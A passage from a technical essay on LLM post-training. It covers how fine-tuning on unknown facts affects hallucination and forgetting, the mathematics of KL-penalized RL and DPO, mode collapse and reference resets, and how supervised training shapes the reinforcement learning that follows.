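Testing the argument requires determining which facts a model has learned. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, estimated this by sampling. They asked Google's base model PaLM 2-S a large set of questions about people, places and works, using ten different prompts with worked examples for each question. For each prompt they took the greedy answer and 16 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They classed a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the facts. The known facts ranged from "highly known", where the greedy answer was always right, to "weakly known", where only sampled answers were ever right.

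They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized sets with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When they stopped training at the best point, after 5 to 10 epochs, the model had learned few of the unknown facts, and removing the unknown facts from the data made almost no difference to its test results. After 50 epochs it had learned them all, and it did worse on the test than a model trained without them.

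A linear formula fitted the results well, explaining 86% of the variation in test accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\, k - 8.3\, u$$

Here k and u are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned to answer. If half the set is known and half is unknown, the formula gives an accuracy of 40.6% once the model has learned only the known half, and 36.4% once it has learned both. Accuracy is low overall partly because the test contains many facts that the model never knew.

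The model lost the most existing knowledge when every training example was unknown to it. It then answered 95.6% of the highly known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% by the end of training. Training on unknown facts also made the model worse at kinds of questions that never appeared in training. For example, learning where places are could make it worse at naming a company's founder. Gekhman and colleagues took this as evidence that the model was learning a general habit of giving ungrounded answers.

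They also replaced the answers to the unknown training questions with "I don't know", in a set where half the questions were unknown. The paper reports accuracy only on the questions the model answered, but multiplying that accuracy by the share of questions answered gives the share of the whole test it got right.

| Training data | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
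| Original answers | Best | 43.0% | 57.0% | 0% |
| Original answers | After 50 epochs | 38.8% | 61.2% | 0% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | Best | 36.3% | 22.4% | 41.3% |
| "I don't know" for unknown facts | After 50 epochs | 34.4% | 21.2% | 44.4% |

The relabeling removed more than half of the wrong answers but also lowered the share of right answers by about seven percentage points. Unnecessary abstention is similar to false refusal. But because the developers had matched the demonstrations to what the model could answer, the method worked far better than copying a labeler's own uncertainty would have. It took 170 model runs per question and depends on short answers that a program can check, so it would be much harder to apply to essays or long explanations.

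### New facts that overwrite old ones

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation for the lost accuracy. They propose that learning new facts damages the model's memory of old ones. In their main experiment, they fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on 8,000 facts it knew well and 8,000 it didn't know. Accuracy on other facts the model knew well peaked at 93% after an epoch or two, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the new facts. Without new facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

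They first tried to prevent the loss by training only some of the parameters. A transformer has attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and seem to store many of the facts. Training only the attention layers kept accuracy on the old facts at 93%, but the model learned just 1% of the new ones. When they trained only the feed-forward layers, the model learned 94% of the new facts and retained 78% of the old ones, nearly the same result as ordinary SFT.

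Self-distillation did well on both counts. Kaplan and colleagues trained the model for one epoch on known facts, so that it learned the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. They then continued with all the facts and added a penalty for departing from the teacher's predictions:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) + \lambda \, \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t} D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

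The sum runs over the M tokens in the batch. The full method also sharpens both distributions with a temperature of 0.5. With this penalty, accuracy on the old facts fell by only about 2 points from its peak, and the model learned almost as many new facts as under ordinary SFT.

A model can learn a new fact while staying close to a teacher that hasn't learned it. With λ = 1 and no sharpening, the loss at one token is lowest when the model's prediction is the average of the demonstrated answer and the teacher's prediction. If the teacher gave the right answer a probability of 2%, the model should give it 51%. Greedy decoding would then choose that answer, and the other answers would keep the proportions they had in the teacher. Penalizing changes to the parameters instead worked far less well, leaving accuracy on the old facts between 78% and 84%.

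The effect also appeared in ordinary instruction data, but it was smaller. After SFT on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts was 7.4 points below the highest level reached in any run, and self-distillation reduced the gap to 1.7 points. Accuracy was only 2.6 points lower than before training with ordinary SFT, and 3.1 points higher with self-distillation. The instruction-following score was also slightly higher with self-distillation.

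To find out why the facts were lost, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned them to real countries. Some had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both sets completely. With a million new facts, the names made from real ones lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while the random identifiers lowered it by no more than 4. The researchers reasoned that both sets should have done equal harm if SFT mainly taught the model to give ungrounded answers, because it knew nothing about either set.

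They also made partly random names and measured how similar the base model's internal representations of each set of names were to its representations of real cities. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities (cosine) | Accuracy lost on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Invented names, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
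| Invented names, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simple model of memory. Each subject has a vector k, called its key, and each answer has a vector u. After one training step on a new subject with answer a, the score of any answer y for an old subject changes by

$$\eta \,\big(u_y \cdot (u_a - \bar u)\big)\,\big(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}\big)$$

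where ū is the average answer vector under the model's current prediction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan toward Greece, because the keys for Bergadena and Milan are similar. A random identifier has a less similar key, so its push on Milan is weaker. Much the same mathematics describes the spread of refusals, where the effect of a training step also depends on the similarity between two prompts.

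### What remains of Schulman's argument

These results undermine one reading of Schulman's argument, that a general habit of guessing causes most of the errors on facts the model used to know. The name-like and random places required equally ungrounded answers, yet only the name-like ones seriously reduced accuracy on those facts. Gekhman, also an author of the later paper, had favored the habit explanation in 2024, but interference between similar facts could have caused much of the accuracy loss reported then.

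But Schulman's main claim was that SFT teaches a model to answer when it should say it doesn't know. Kaplan and colleagues counted a wrong answer as a hallucination only if the model had previously answered the question correctly, and their training data included no examples of a model abstaining. A model could keep every fact it had learned and still invent birthplaces for authors it has no information about. Self-distillation would do little to prevent this, because the frozen teacher has already learned to answer every question.

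The random identifiers are also an imperfect test of whether the model learned a habit of guessing. If habits spread through similarity, as refusals do, a model that learns to guess about city-like names should guess more about real cities than one that learns to guess about strings of random characters. The graded results in the table would fit this explanation too. The model's internal representations of real places shifted about twice as far with invented names as with random identifiers, which is more direct evidence for interference.

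Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, found something closer to a learned habit. They taught a model facts about fictional people, including their university, major and year of birth, then fine-tuned it on questions about such people. When all the questions about one type of fact, such as majors, were about people new to the model, its accuracy on majors it had already learned fell by more than half. Accuracy fell considerably less when some of those questions were about familiar people, even with the same number of new facts.

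Dang and colleagues found that the model paid less attention to the person's name when answering. This makes sense because, when all the people in the data are unfamiliar, a name doesn't at first help predict the person's major, and the model can reach the same loss from the wording of the question. If some of the people are familiar, using the name still lowers the loss. Adding a few known facts at the end of training restored much of the attention and the accuracy. The errors spread to other tasks mainly when the questions shared words, even if their meanings differed. Half the facts in the main data of Kaplan and colleagues' study were known, which may have kept attention to the name from falling.

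Language models can learn to guess confidently without seeing any demonstrations. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch on invented biographies. As soon as the models learned facts about particular people, they also made overconfident predictions about people they had never seen. Further training on new people quickly damaged the stored facts, mostly in the feed-forward layers. SFT on confident answers probably strengthens a tendency that next-token training already produces.

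Schulman's argument therefore still gives a good reason why imitation doesn't teach a model to recognize the limits of its knowledge, but it no longer explains most of the measured loss of known facts. Self-distillation or leaving unknown facts out of the training data protects existing knowledge, while getting a model to admit ignorance requires examples of abstaining that match what it knows, or a score that penalizes wrong answers. Balancing abstention against answering is still hard in 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often on factual questions than Mythos 5 did, and gives more correct and more incorrect answers.

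## The fine-tuned model as the reference policy in reinforcement learning

A reward model learns from people's comparisons of particular responses, so its scores are most reliable for similar responses. For InstructGPT, labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and Ouyang and colleagues report that most of these responses came from SFT models. Even on this kind of text, the reward models predicted labelers' choices only about 72% of the time. RL then trains the model to produce whatever scores highest. If the model moves far from the SFT model, it produces text unlike any that labelers compared, where a high score may be a mistake. OpenAI therefore penalized the RL model for departing from a frozen copy of the SFT model, the reference policy.

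Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that RL would need some restraint even with a perfect reward. A model earns the highest average reward by giving only the top-scoring response, because any probability on the second best lowers the average. A model that reached this optimum would answer every request for a story about a frog with the same story.

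### InstructGPT's objective

OpenAI trained the RL model π_φ to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\phi}\left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\left[\log \pi_\phi(x)\right]$$

The first term, r(x, y), is the reward model's score for a whole response that the RL model has written. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the labelers' demonstrations averaged zero, so a positive score means the reward model rates a response above the average demonstration.

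The second term is the penalty, and β sets its strength. The probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one part per token. If the RL model writes a token that it gave a probability of 0.5 and the SFT model gave 0.1, that token adds β × 1.61 to the penalty. If the probabilities were swapped, the token would subtract the same amount. Averaged over the RL model's own responses, the logarithm is the KL divergence from the RL model to the SFT model, so the average penalty can't be negative.

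The third term, weighted by γ, is the pretraining objective. OpenAI added it because RL had made the model worse on some public tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. This term keeps the model close to ordinary web text, while the KL penalty keeps it close to the demonstrations.

Many later systems use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to a prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Lambert notes that GRPO usually puts the penalty directly into the loss instead of subtracting it from the reward.

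Unlike the SFT loss, the RL penalty has the model being trained as the first argument of the divergence. It therefore strongly discourages writing things that the SFT model almost never writes, but only weakly discourages dropping things that it often writes. If the SFT model answers "Yes" and "No" equally often, an RL model that always says "Yes" incurs a penalty of only 0.69β. With β = 0.1, a gain of 0.07 in reward is enough to outweigh this penalty.

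### The best policy under the penalty

Leaving out the pretraining term and writing π_ref for the reference policy, the objective for one prompt is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \left[ r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

Since r equals β log exp(r/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}$$

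The denominator isn't a probability distribution yet, because it doesn't sum to one. Dividing it by its sum, Z(x), gives a distribution π*:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad J(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

Z(x) doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the best policy, and maximizing the penalized reward is the same as minimizing the reverse KL divergence to π*, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows. The objective thus involves two reverse KL divergences, one to the SFT model as the penalty and one to π* as the quantity minimized overall.

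Korbak and colleagues read the formula for π* as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, which describes how plausible each response was before anyone scored it. The factor exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and π* is the posterior. On this reading, RL with a penalty updates the demonstrators' distribution instead of replacing it.

Z(x) cancels when one compares two responses, which leaves

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi^*(y_1 \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1 \mid x)} \; \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y_2) - r(x,y_1)}{\beta}\right)$$

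Suppose the SFT model gives a typical answer with probability 0.9 and an unusual one with probability 0.01, and the reward model scores them 1 and 2. The unusual answer starts at odds of 1 to 90 relative to the typical one. The table shows these odds under the best policy for several values of β.

| β | Odds of unusual to typical |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.222 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 245 |
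| 0.05 | 5.4 million |

At β = 1 the model nearly always gives the answer most demonstrators would have given, even though the reward model scores the unusual answer higher. At β = 0.1 it nearly always gives the unusual answer. The two are equally likely when β equals the difference in reward divided by the difference in log reference probability, here 1/log 90. Both answers stay common only within a fairly narrow range of β.

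If the reference probability of a response is zero, its probability under π* is also zero, whatever the reward. A language model never assigns a response a probability of exactly zero, but the practical result is similar. A response that the SFT model finds 10³⁰ times less likely than its usual one needs a reward 69β higher to become equally likely under π*. RL also has to sample the response before it can learn from its reward, and that won't happen at those odds.

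The demonstrators' habits therefore persist wherever they don't affect the reward. Suppose 90% of the refusals in the SFT data open with an apology, and the reward model scores refusals the same with or without one. The best policy still opens 90% of its refusals with an apology, at any value of β.

An overconfident reference policy can also disrupt training. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this on control tasks, using references that differed only in how much their actions spread around the same average behavior, which earned 60% of the best possible score. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL penalty and the gradients exploded, and learning slowed or failed. An SFT model that has nearly memorized one wording per prompt might be a poor reference for the same reason, although language models choose among discrete tokens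 and the control tasks used continuous actions.

### The reference in direct preference optimization

DPO trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model or any sampling, but it uses the same reference policy. The usual reward model learns from a pair, with y_w preferred to y_l, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Rearranging the formula for the best policy expresses the reward in terms of that policy:

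$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Both responses answer the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the model in training in place of π* gives the DPO loss:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right)$$

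The loss measures each change relative to the reference and has no separate penalty. If training starts from the reference, both logarithms are zero at first and every pair has a loss of 0.69, even pairs where the SFT model already favored the better response.

Suppose annotators prefer the unusual answer in the example above to the typical one 90% of the time. The loss is lowest when the expression in the large brackets is log 9, or about 2.2. With β = 1, the odds of the unusual answer must rise ninefold, from 1:90 to 1:10, and the model still usually gives the answer that annotators like less. With β = 0.1, the odds must rise by a factor of 9¹⁰, to about 39 million to 1. Ye and colleagues faced the same dilemma between a weak and a strong penalty when their annotators were unreliable.

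### Whether the penalty preserves variety

Korbak and colleagues credit the KL penalty with preserving the original model's fluency and diversity. But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that, with common settings, the optimal policy puts most of its probability on one kind of answer, so even perfect training would produce a repetitive model.

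Their argument starts from the odds formula. If two answers are equally likely under the reference and one scores 0.1 higher, a β of 0.001 makes the higher-scoring one about 2.7 × 10⁴³ times as likely as the other under the best policy. Developers do use values that small. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that the penalty prevents collapse, because every response that the reference can produce keeps some probability. But that probability can be very small. In the last row of the table above, the typical answer has a probability of about two in ten million.

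When two answers earn the same reward, as two correct solutions to a mathematics problem usually do, the exponential factor is 1 and their odds stay the same as in the reference policy. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that RL with a penalty never makes the rarer of two equally good answers more likely relative to the other, and that lowering β doesn't help. They consider this a failure of diversity, which is fair if the aim is to make all good answers common. But the best policy is still exactly as varied among correct answers as the SFT model was. As β approaches zero, it becomes the SFT model's distribution with the wrong answers removed, which is also the target of SFT on filtered samples.

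GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either "1" or "2", with a reward of 1 for either. Across a range of penalties, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one answer, mostly "1", which the original model also favored. The formula doesn't predict this collapse, because the best policy would have kept the original model's odds and so could never have favored "2". According to the abstract of the paper's conference version, the objective causes the collapse whichever training algorithm is used, but in this experiment the training process seems to have contributed a good deal.

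*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, by d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), describes how that can happen. RL learns from the responses it samples, so a solution with a small early lead is sampled more, reinforced more and then sampled more still. A simplified model, in which each answer y has its own adjustable score, makes this concrete. One step of RL without a penalty changes that score in proportion to

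$$p_y \, (r_y - \bar r)$$

where p_y is the answer's probability, r_y its reward and r̄ the model's average reward. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and wrong answers have the remaining 0.1. The average reward is 0.9, so the first answer's score rises by 0.06 units and the second's by 0.03. Both are correct, but the common one pulls ahead. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, likewise trace the pressure to the reward objective. The penalty only pushes against it, they argue, and has to be tuned carefully to succeed.

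*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a third cause, which applies when the model can't represent the best policy exactly. Suppose a reference is right half the time and spreads its correct answers evenly over 100 solutions. A model that always gives the same one of these solutions gets a reward of 1 and has a divergence of 5.3 from the reference. A model that uses all 100 equally but is wrong 1% of the time gets an average reward of 0.99 and has a divergence of 0.64. The varied model scores higher on the penalized objective when β = 0.01 (0.984 to 0.947), but the repetitive one scores higher when β = 0.001 (0.995 to 0.989), because the penalty is then too weak for the loss of 99 solutions to outweigh a small gain in accuracy.

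### Varying the strength of the penalty

If weak penalties let variety disappear, a stronger one might preserve it. D'Aliberti and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on tasks that each have several valid solutions, using a program that checks each answer and identifies which solution it uses. They measure variety as the chance that two correct responses to a prompt use different solutions. Ordinary RL without their remedy lowered this figure in 14 of 15 comparisons on Qwen2.5-3B. On the Python task, the number of test problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from 73 of 128 to 22 in the worst case.

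For the penalty experiment, they used the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, took the initial model as the reference, and tried six values of β from 0.001 to 0.3. They compared the results with their own method, replay, which stores one example of each correct solution the model finds and keeps training on all of them equally. In effect, replay adds a little SFT on the model's own solutions during RL. The table shows two tasks. In PantryPlan, the model picks ingredients that meet nutritional targets, and in MathIR, it solves algebra problems in a series of steps.

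| Task | Training | Variety | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PantryPlan | Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.931 | 0.825 |
| PantryPlan | Replay | 0.557 | 0.797 |
| MathIR | Penalty, β = 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.207 |
| MathIR | Replay | 0.039 | 0.816 |

On PantryPlan, the strong penalty kept nearly all the variety without reducing accuracy. On MathIR, it preserved a little more variety than replay, but the model solved only a quarter as many problems. This comparison somewhat overstates how much the penalty hurts accuracy, because replay also helps the model learn. In a separate tuning experiment, the ordinary RL method without replay reached success rates of about 0.46 on MathIR and 0.53 on PantryPlan. Compared with that baseline, the strong penalty roughly halved success on MathIR and raised it by half on PantryPlan.

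The difference probably comes from the reference. The initial model already had a variety of 0.91 on PantryPlan, so staying close to it worked well. On MathIR the model evidently had much to learn, and a strong penalty prevented it from learning. D'Aliberti and colleagues conclude that the penalty can preserve only the diversity its reference already has, while replay can preserve only the solutions the model happens to find. These results are for one very small model, and the reference wasn't an SFT model trained for these tasks. But if the reference were an SFT model whose demonstrations came from one or two similar teachers, a strong penalty would likewise preserve their narrow range.

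Another approach is to change the reward. GX-Chen and colleagues give every response above a quality threshold a bonus that cancels its disadvantage under the reference. In the earlier example, if both answers were equally good, the unusual one would get an extra β log 90, and the two would be equally likely under the best policy. In the experiment with "1" and "2", many runs then gave both answers about equally often. On creative requests to Qwen3-1.7B, a reward model that hadn't been used in training scored the method's answers higher than GRPO's. The method also produced more distinct kinds of answer per prompt (4.1 or 4.6, depending on the type of penalty, compared with 4.0 for GRPO). Measured with embeddings, its answers were no more diverse in meaning than GRPO's, and less diverse than the original model's.

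### Moving the reference during training

A fixed reference can also limit improvement during a long training run. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained in two stages, with a comparison in the second stage between a penalty of β = 0.001 and no penalty. The penalty, which still measured divergence from the original model, quickly reduced that divergence to near zero, and scores on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition stopped improving much.

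In *Scaling Up RL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia address this problem by keeping the penalty but updating the reference during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for about 16,000 GPU hours. Although β was only 0.0001, the penalty came to dominate the loss as the model moved away from its starting point. Whenever progress stalled or test scores fell, they replaced the reference with a recent copy of the model and restarted the optimizer. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) calls this technique ProRL, for prolonged RL.

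Liu and colleagues thought that dropping the penalty, as others had done, suited base models with no supervised training. Their starting model could already write coherent reasoning, so they had more reason to keep the penalty. In a short comparison, the model's entropy fell sharply without the penalty and stayed higher with it.

The finished model improved by 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles, though part of the last gain came from learning to put answers in the requested format. Simply extending the first run led to a sudden drop in programming scores, and training recovered after a reset. It's harder to say what the resets contributed, because each one also restarted the optimizer, and between runs the team added data, changed the reward and sampled more responses per prompt.

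The formula for the best policy shows what resets do in the ideal case. If training reaches the best policy exactly in each round and the reference then moves there, the exponential factors multiply. After t rounds,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,t\, r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore produce the same odds as one round at β = 0.1, 245 to 1 in favor of the unusual answer. The original SFT model is still in the formula, so two equally rewarded answers keep the odds they had after SFT, however often the reference changes.

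If resets don't change the policy that training aims for, they can only help by making it easier to reach, and Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* that they can. The danger is that an excellent answer may become very unlikely while the average reward is still rising. In the simplified model above, suppose an excellent answer (reward 1) has a probability of 0.1, a decent one (0.9) has 0.8 and a bad one (0) has 0.1. The average reward is 0.82. One step raises the excellent answer's score by 0.1 × 0.18 = 0.018 units and the decent one's by 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.064. After rescaling, the excellent answer is less likely but the average reward is higher, because most of the improvement came from replacing bad answers with decent ones.

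Huang and colleagues construct a case in which the original model finds the best response in at least about one of every six attempts, yet RL drives that response's probability almost to zero. Training then needs an enormous number of steps to recover. A penalty for moving away from the original model doesn't prevent this, because the penalty must be weak for the model to come close to the maximum reward, and a weak penalty does little until the probability has already collapsed. With resets, each round can use a strong penalty because it only has to achieve a small improvement. If each round comes close enough to its target, then for most prompts the model still produces the best response at least half as often as the original did. The guarantees for complete algorithms cover simplified versions of GRPO and similar methods, in models that learn only a final layer on top of fixed features.

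*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that, with a reward model, resetting the reference worked better than keeping it fixed and dividing β by 2, 3, 4 and so on in successive rounds, even though both schedules have the same best policy in each round. After several resets, the model may be far from the text on which the reward model was trained, which seems to conflict with the penalty's original purpose. The paper's explanation for the better result is that a moving reference keeps the model near a region where the reward model was still accurate in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty toward a distant reference lets it move away from such a region.

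### Training without a penalty

Many developers of open models now leave out the penalty for diverging from the reference policy. *Olmo 3* explains that removing it lets the model change more freely and caused neither instability nor over-optimization. *Mellum2 Technical Report* says that recent large open RL systems have converged on this choice. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, says its developers left the penalty out because their two H100 processors didn't have enough memory for both the model and its reference.

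The case for the penalty is weaker when a program checks the answers. A reward model can misjudge unfamiliar text, but a program can check the solution to an equation even if it looks nothing like the demonstrations. Even for learned rewards, the benefit is uncertain. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites a finding that, at a given distance from the original model, an explicit penalty raises the reward model's score but not the true reward. On that evidence, developers could do about as well by stopping RL at a chosen distance.

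Without a penalty, other parts of the recipe limit how fast the model changes. The most important is clipping. GRPO and its relatives sample a batch of responses from the current model, π_old, and then update the model on them several times. If ρ is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, and A is how far the response scored above or below its group's average, the training program maximizes

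$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \text{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\, 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\, A\big)$$

With both limits at 0.2, an update gets no further benefit from raising a good response's probability once it has risen by 20%. Olmo 3 uses a higher upper limit, and Liu and colleagues set theirs to 0.4 so that the probabilities of unlikely tokens can rise further. Mellum2's developers also ignore any token whose probability differs too much between the sampling software and the training software.

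Clipping limits how far the model moves from the version that generated the current batch, so over many batches it can still move far from the SFT model. A probability that rises 20% in each of 50 batches ends up about 9,100 times as high. Huang and colleagues find that clipping mainly reduces the noise from responses whose probabilities have changed a lot. In their theory, the penalty for moving away from the SFT model, rather than clipping, keeps training on a manageable path.

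Some penalties also serve this short-range purpose. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) trained small models from scratch, so it had no SFT model to stay close to and instead penalized divergence from the model that had just produced the samples. When the reward was rare and came only at the end of a task, GRPO failed without this penalty, and its errors increased during training. The lack of problems with Olmo 3 may therefore not carry over to every task and starting model.

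When the KL penalty is very weak or absent, the behaviors a model keeps from SFT depend on what the reward measures. During an early RL run on the version of Mellum2 meant to give brief answers, the model began writing its reasoning in the answer itself, without the markers that the reasoning version uses to separate the two. The reward did not discourage this, and there was no reference policy to limit the change. The developers added a penalty for verbosity in that version. Nvidia's model had a very weak KL penalty but still started repeating its answers without ending the response, and Liu and colleagues also corrected this through the reward.

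A more selective penalty might preserve useful variety without holding the model to its reference's mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes one called CoKL, which compares the two models only on their correct responses:

$$L_{\text{CoKL}}(x) = D_{KL}\big(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^+_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

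The plus sign means that wrong responses have been removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to one. If the reference solves a problem with one method in 8% of attempts and with another in 2%, the penalty is zero for any model that uses the two methods in a ratio of four to one, whether it succeeds 10% of the time or always. The reference comes first in this divergence, as the data do in SFT, so the penalty is infinite for a model that never uses the rarer method.

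## How much supervised training helps the reinforcement learning that follows

RL trains only on responses sampled from the current model. Even without a KL penalty, the starting model therefore affects how often early responses succeed and which alternatives are never sampled.

### Enough successes to learn from

Suppose a program gives each response a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. Basic policy-gradient RL changes the parameters in the direction

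$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\, r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big]$$

If every sampled response is wrong, every term is zero and the model doesn't change. GRPO also learns nothing from a group of responses that are all correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, the chance that a group of G responses contains both successes and failures is

$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G$$

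| Success rate | Useful groups of eight |
|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.08% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

SFT that raises the success rate from 0.01% to 10% makes a useful group about 700 times as likely.

In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) report a case where RL failed without SFT. They wanted AI agents to prefer tools with limited permissions, such as a calendar reader, over tools with access to everything. During training, each limited tool failed on the first call and worked on the second. The reward was 1 for finishing with limited tools alone and −1 for using a powerful tool before trying all the limited ones. When RL started directly from Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, the reward fell to near zero and stayed there. When RL followed SFT on 1,994 demonstrations by a much larger Qwen model, the reward rose steadily almost to its maximum.

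Yang and colleagues suspect that the model couldn't yet produce valid tool calls over several turns. Alibaba had already trained it to reason and follow instructions, though the paper describes it as a raw pretrained model. The 2,048-token response limit may also have contributed, because a model trained to reason at length could reach it before calling any tool. An attempt without a valid call would earn 0.1 minus small penalties, which is close to where the reward got stuck. SFT clearly solved the problem in this run, but a longer limit might have helped too.

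Other developers have skipped SFT successfully. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek-R1, learned to reason using only RL, although its writing mixed languages and was hard to read. In *GIFT*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared RL with and without SFT first on two base models. SFT used 10,000 solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and RL used 10,000 other problems. The table shows average scores on six tests of mathematics and programming.

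| Base model | SFT only | RL only | SFT, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.22 | 53.92 | 55.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.98 | 26.26 | 34.12 |

Skipping SFT lowered the Qwen model's score by about one point and the Llama model's by about eight. Their initial success rates probably explain much of the difference. In *On the Generalization of SFT*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the Llama base model solved 1.9% of the problems in the Math500 test, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a math-specialized relative of the Qwen model, solved 40.1%. Llama may have failed some problems because its answers were in the wrong format, which SFT also corrects.

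### Stopping SFT early

SFT can teach a model facts that it would otherwise have to discover during RL, though too much SFT can make the model a worse starting point. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a simulated app in which a model has to click from one screen to another. The researchers chose uncommon icons and named them at random, so a model couldn't guess where a click would lead. GPT-4o reached the target in fewer than 2% of attempts. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reached it in 14% after SFT on data that included every direct link between screens, which spared it from having to discover those links by clicking. RL then raised its success rate to 17%.

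The researchers also started RL from versions of the model trained with one to five epochs of SFT. The one-epoch version earned the lowest reward at first, but it learned faster and settled at the highest reward. They concluded that it had kept more variety and could adapt more easily. They measured reward during RL training, not accuracy on new tasks, and didn't include a version without SFT in this comparison.

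Extra epochs of SFT could harm the RL that follows, because each one makes the demonstrated action more likely and the alternatives less likely. If a useful alternative has a probability of 10%, it appears at least once in eight samples 57% of the time. If more SFT lowers its probability to 0.1%, it appears only 0.8% of the time, so RL rarely gets a chance to reward it.

### SFT as a policy gradient

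Another option is to change the SFT loss. Wu and colleagues begin by rewriting the SFT gradient for a demonstration y* as if the model had sampled its own responses:

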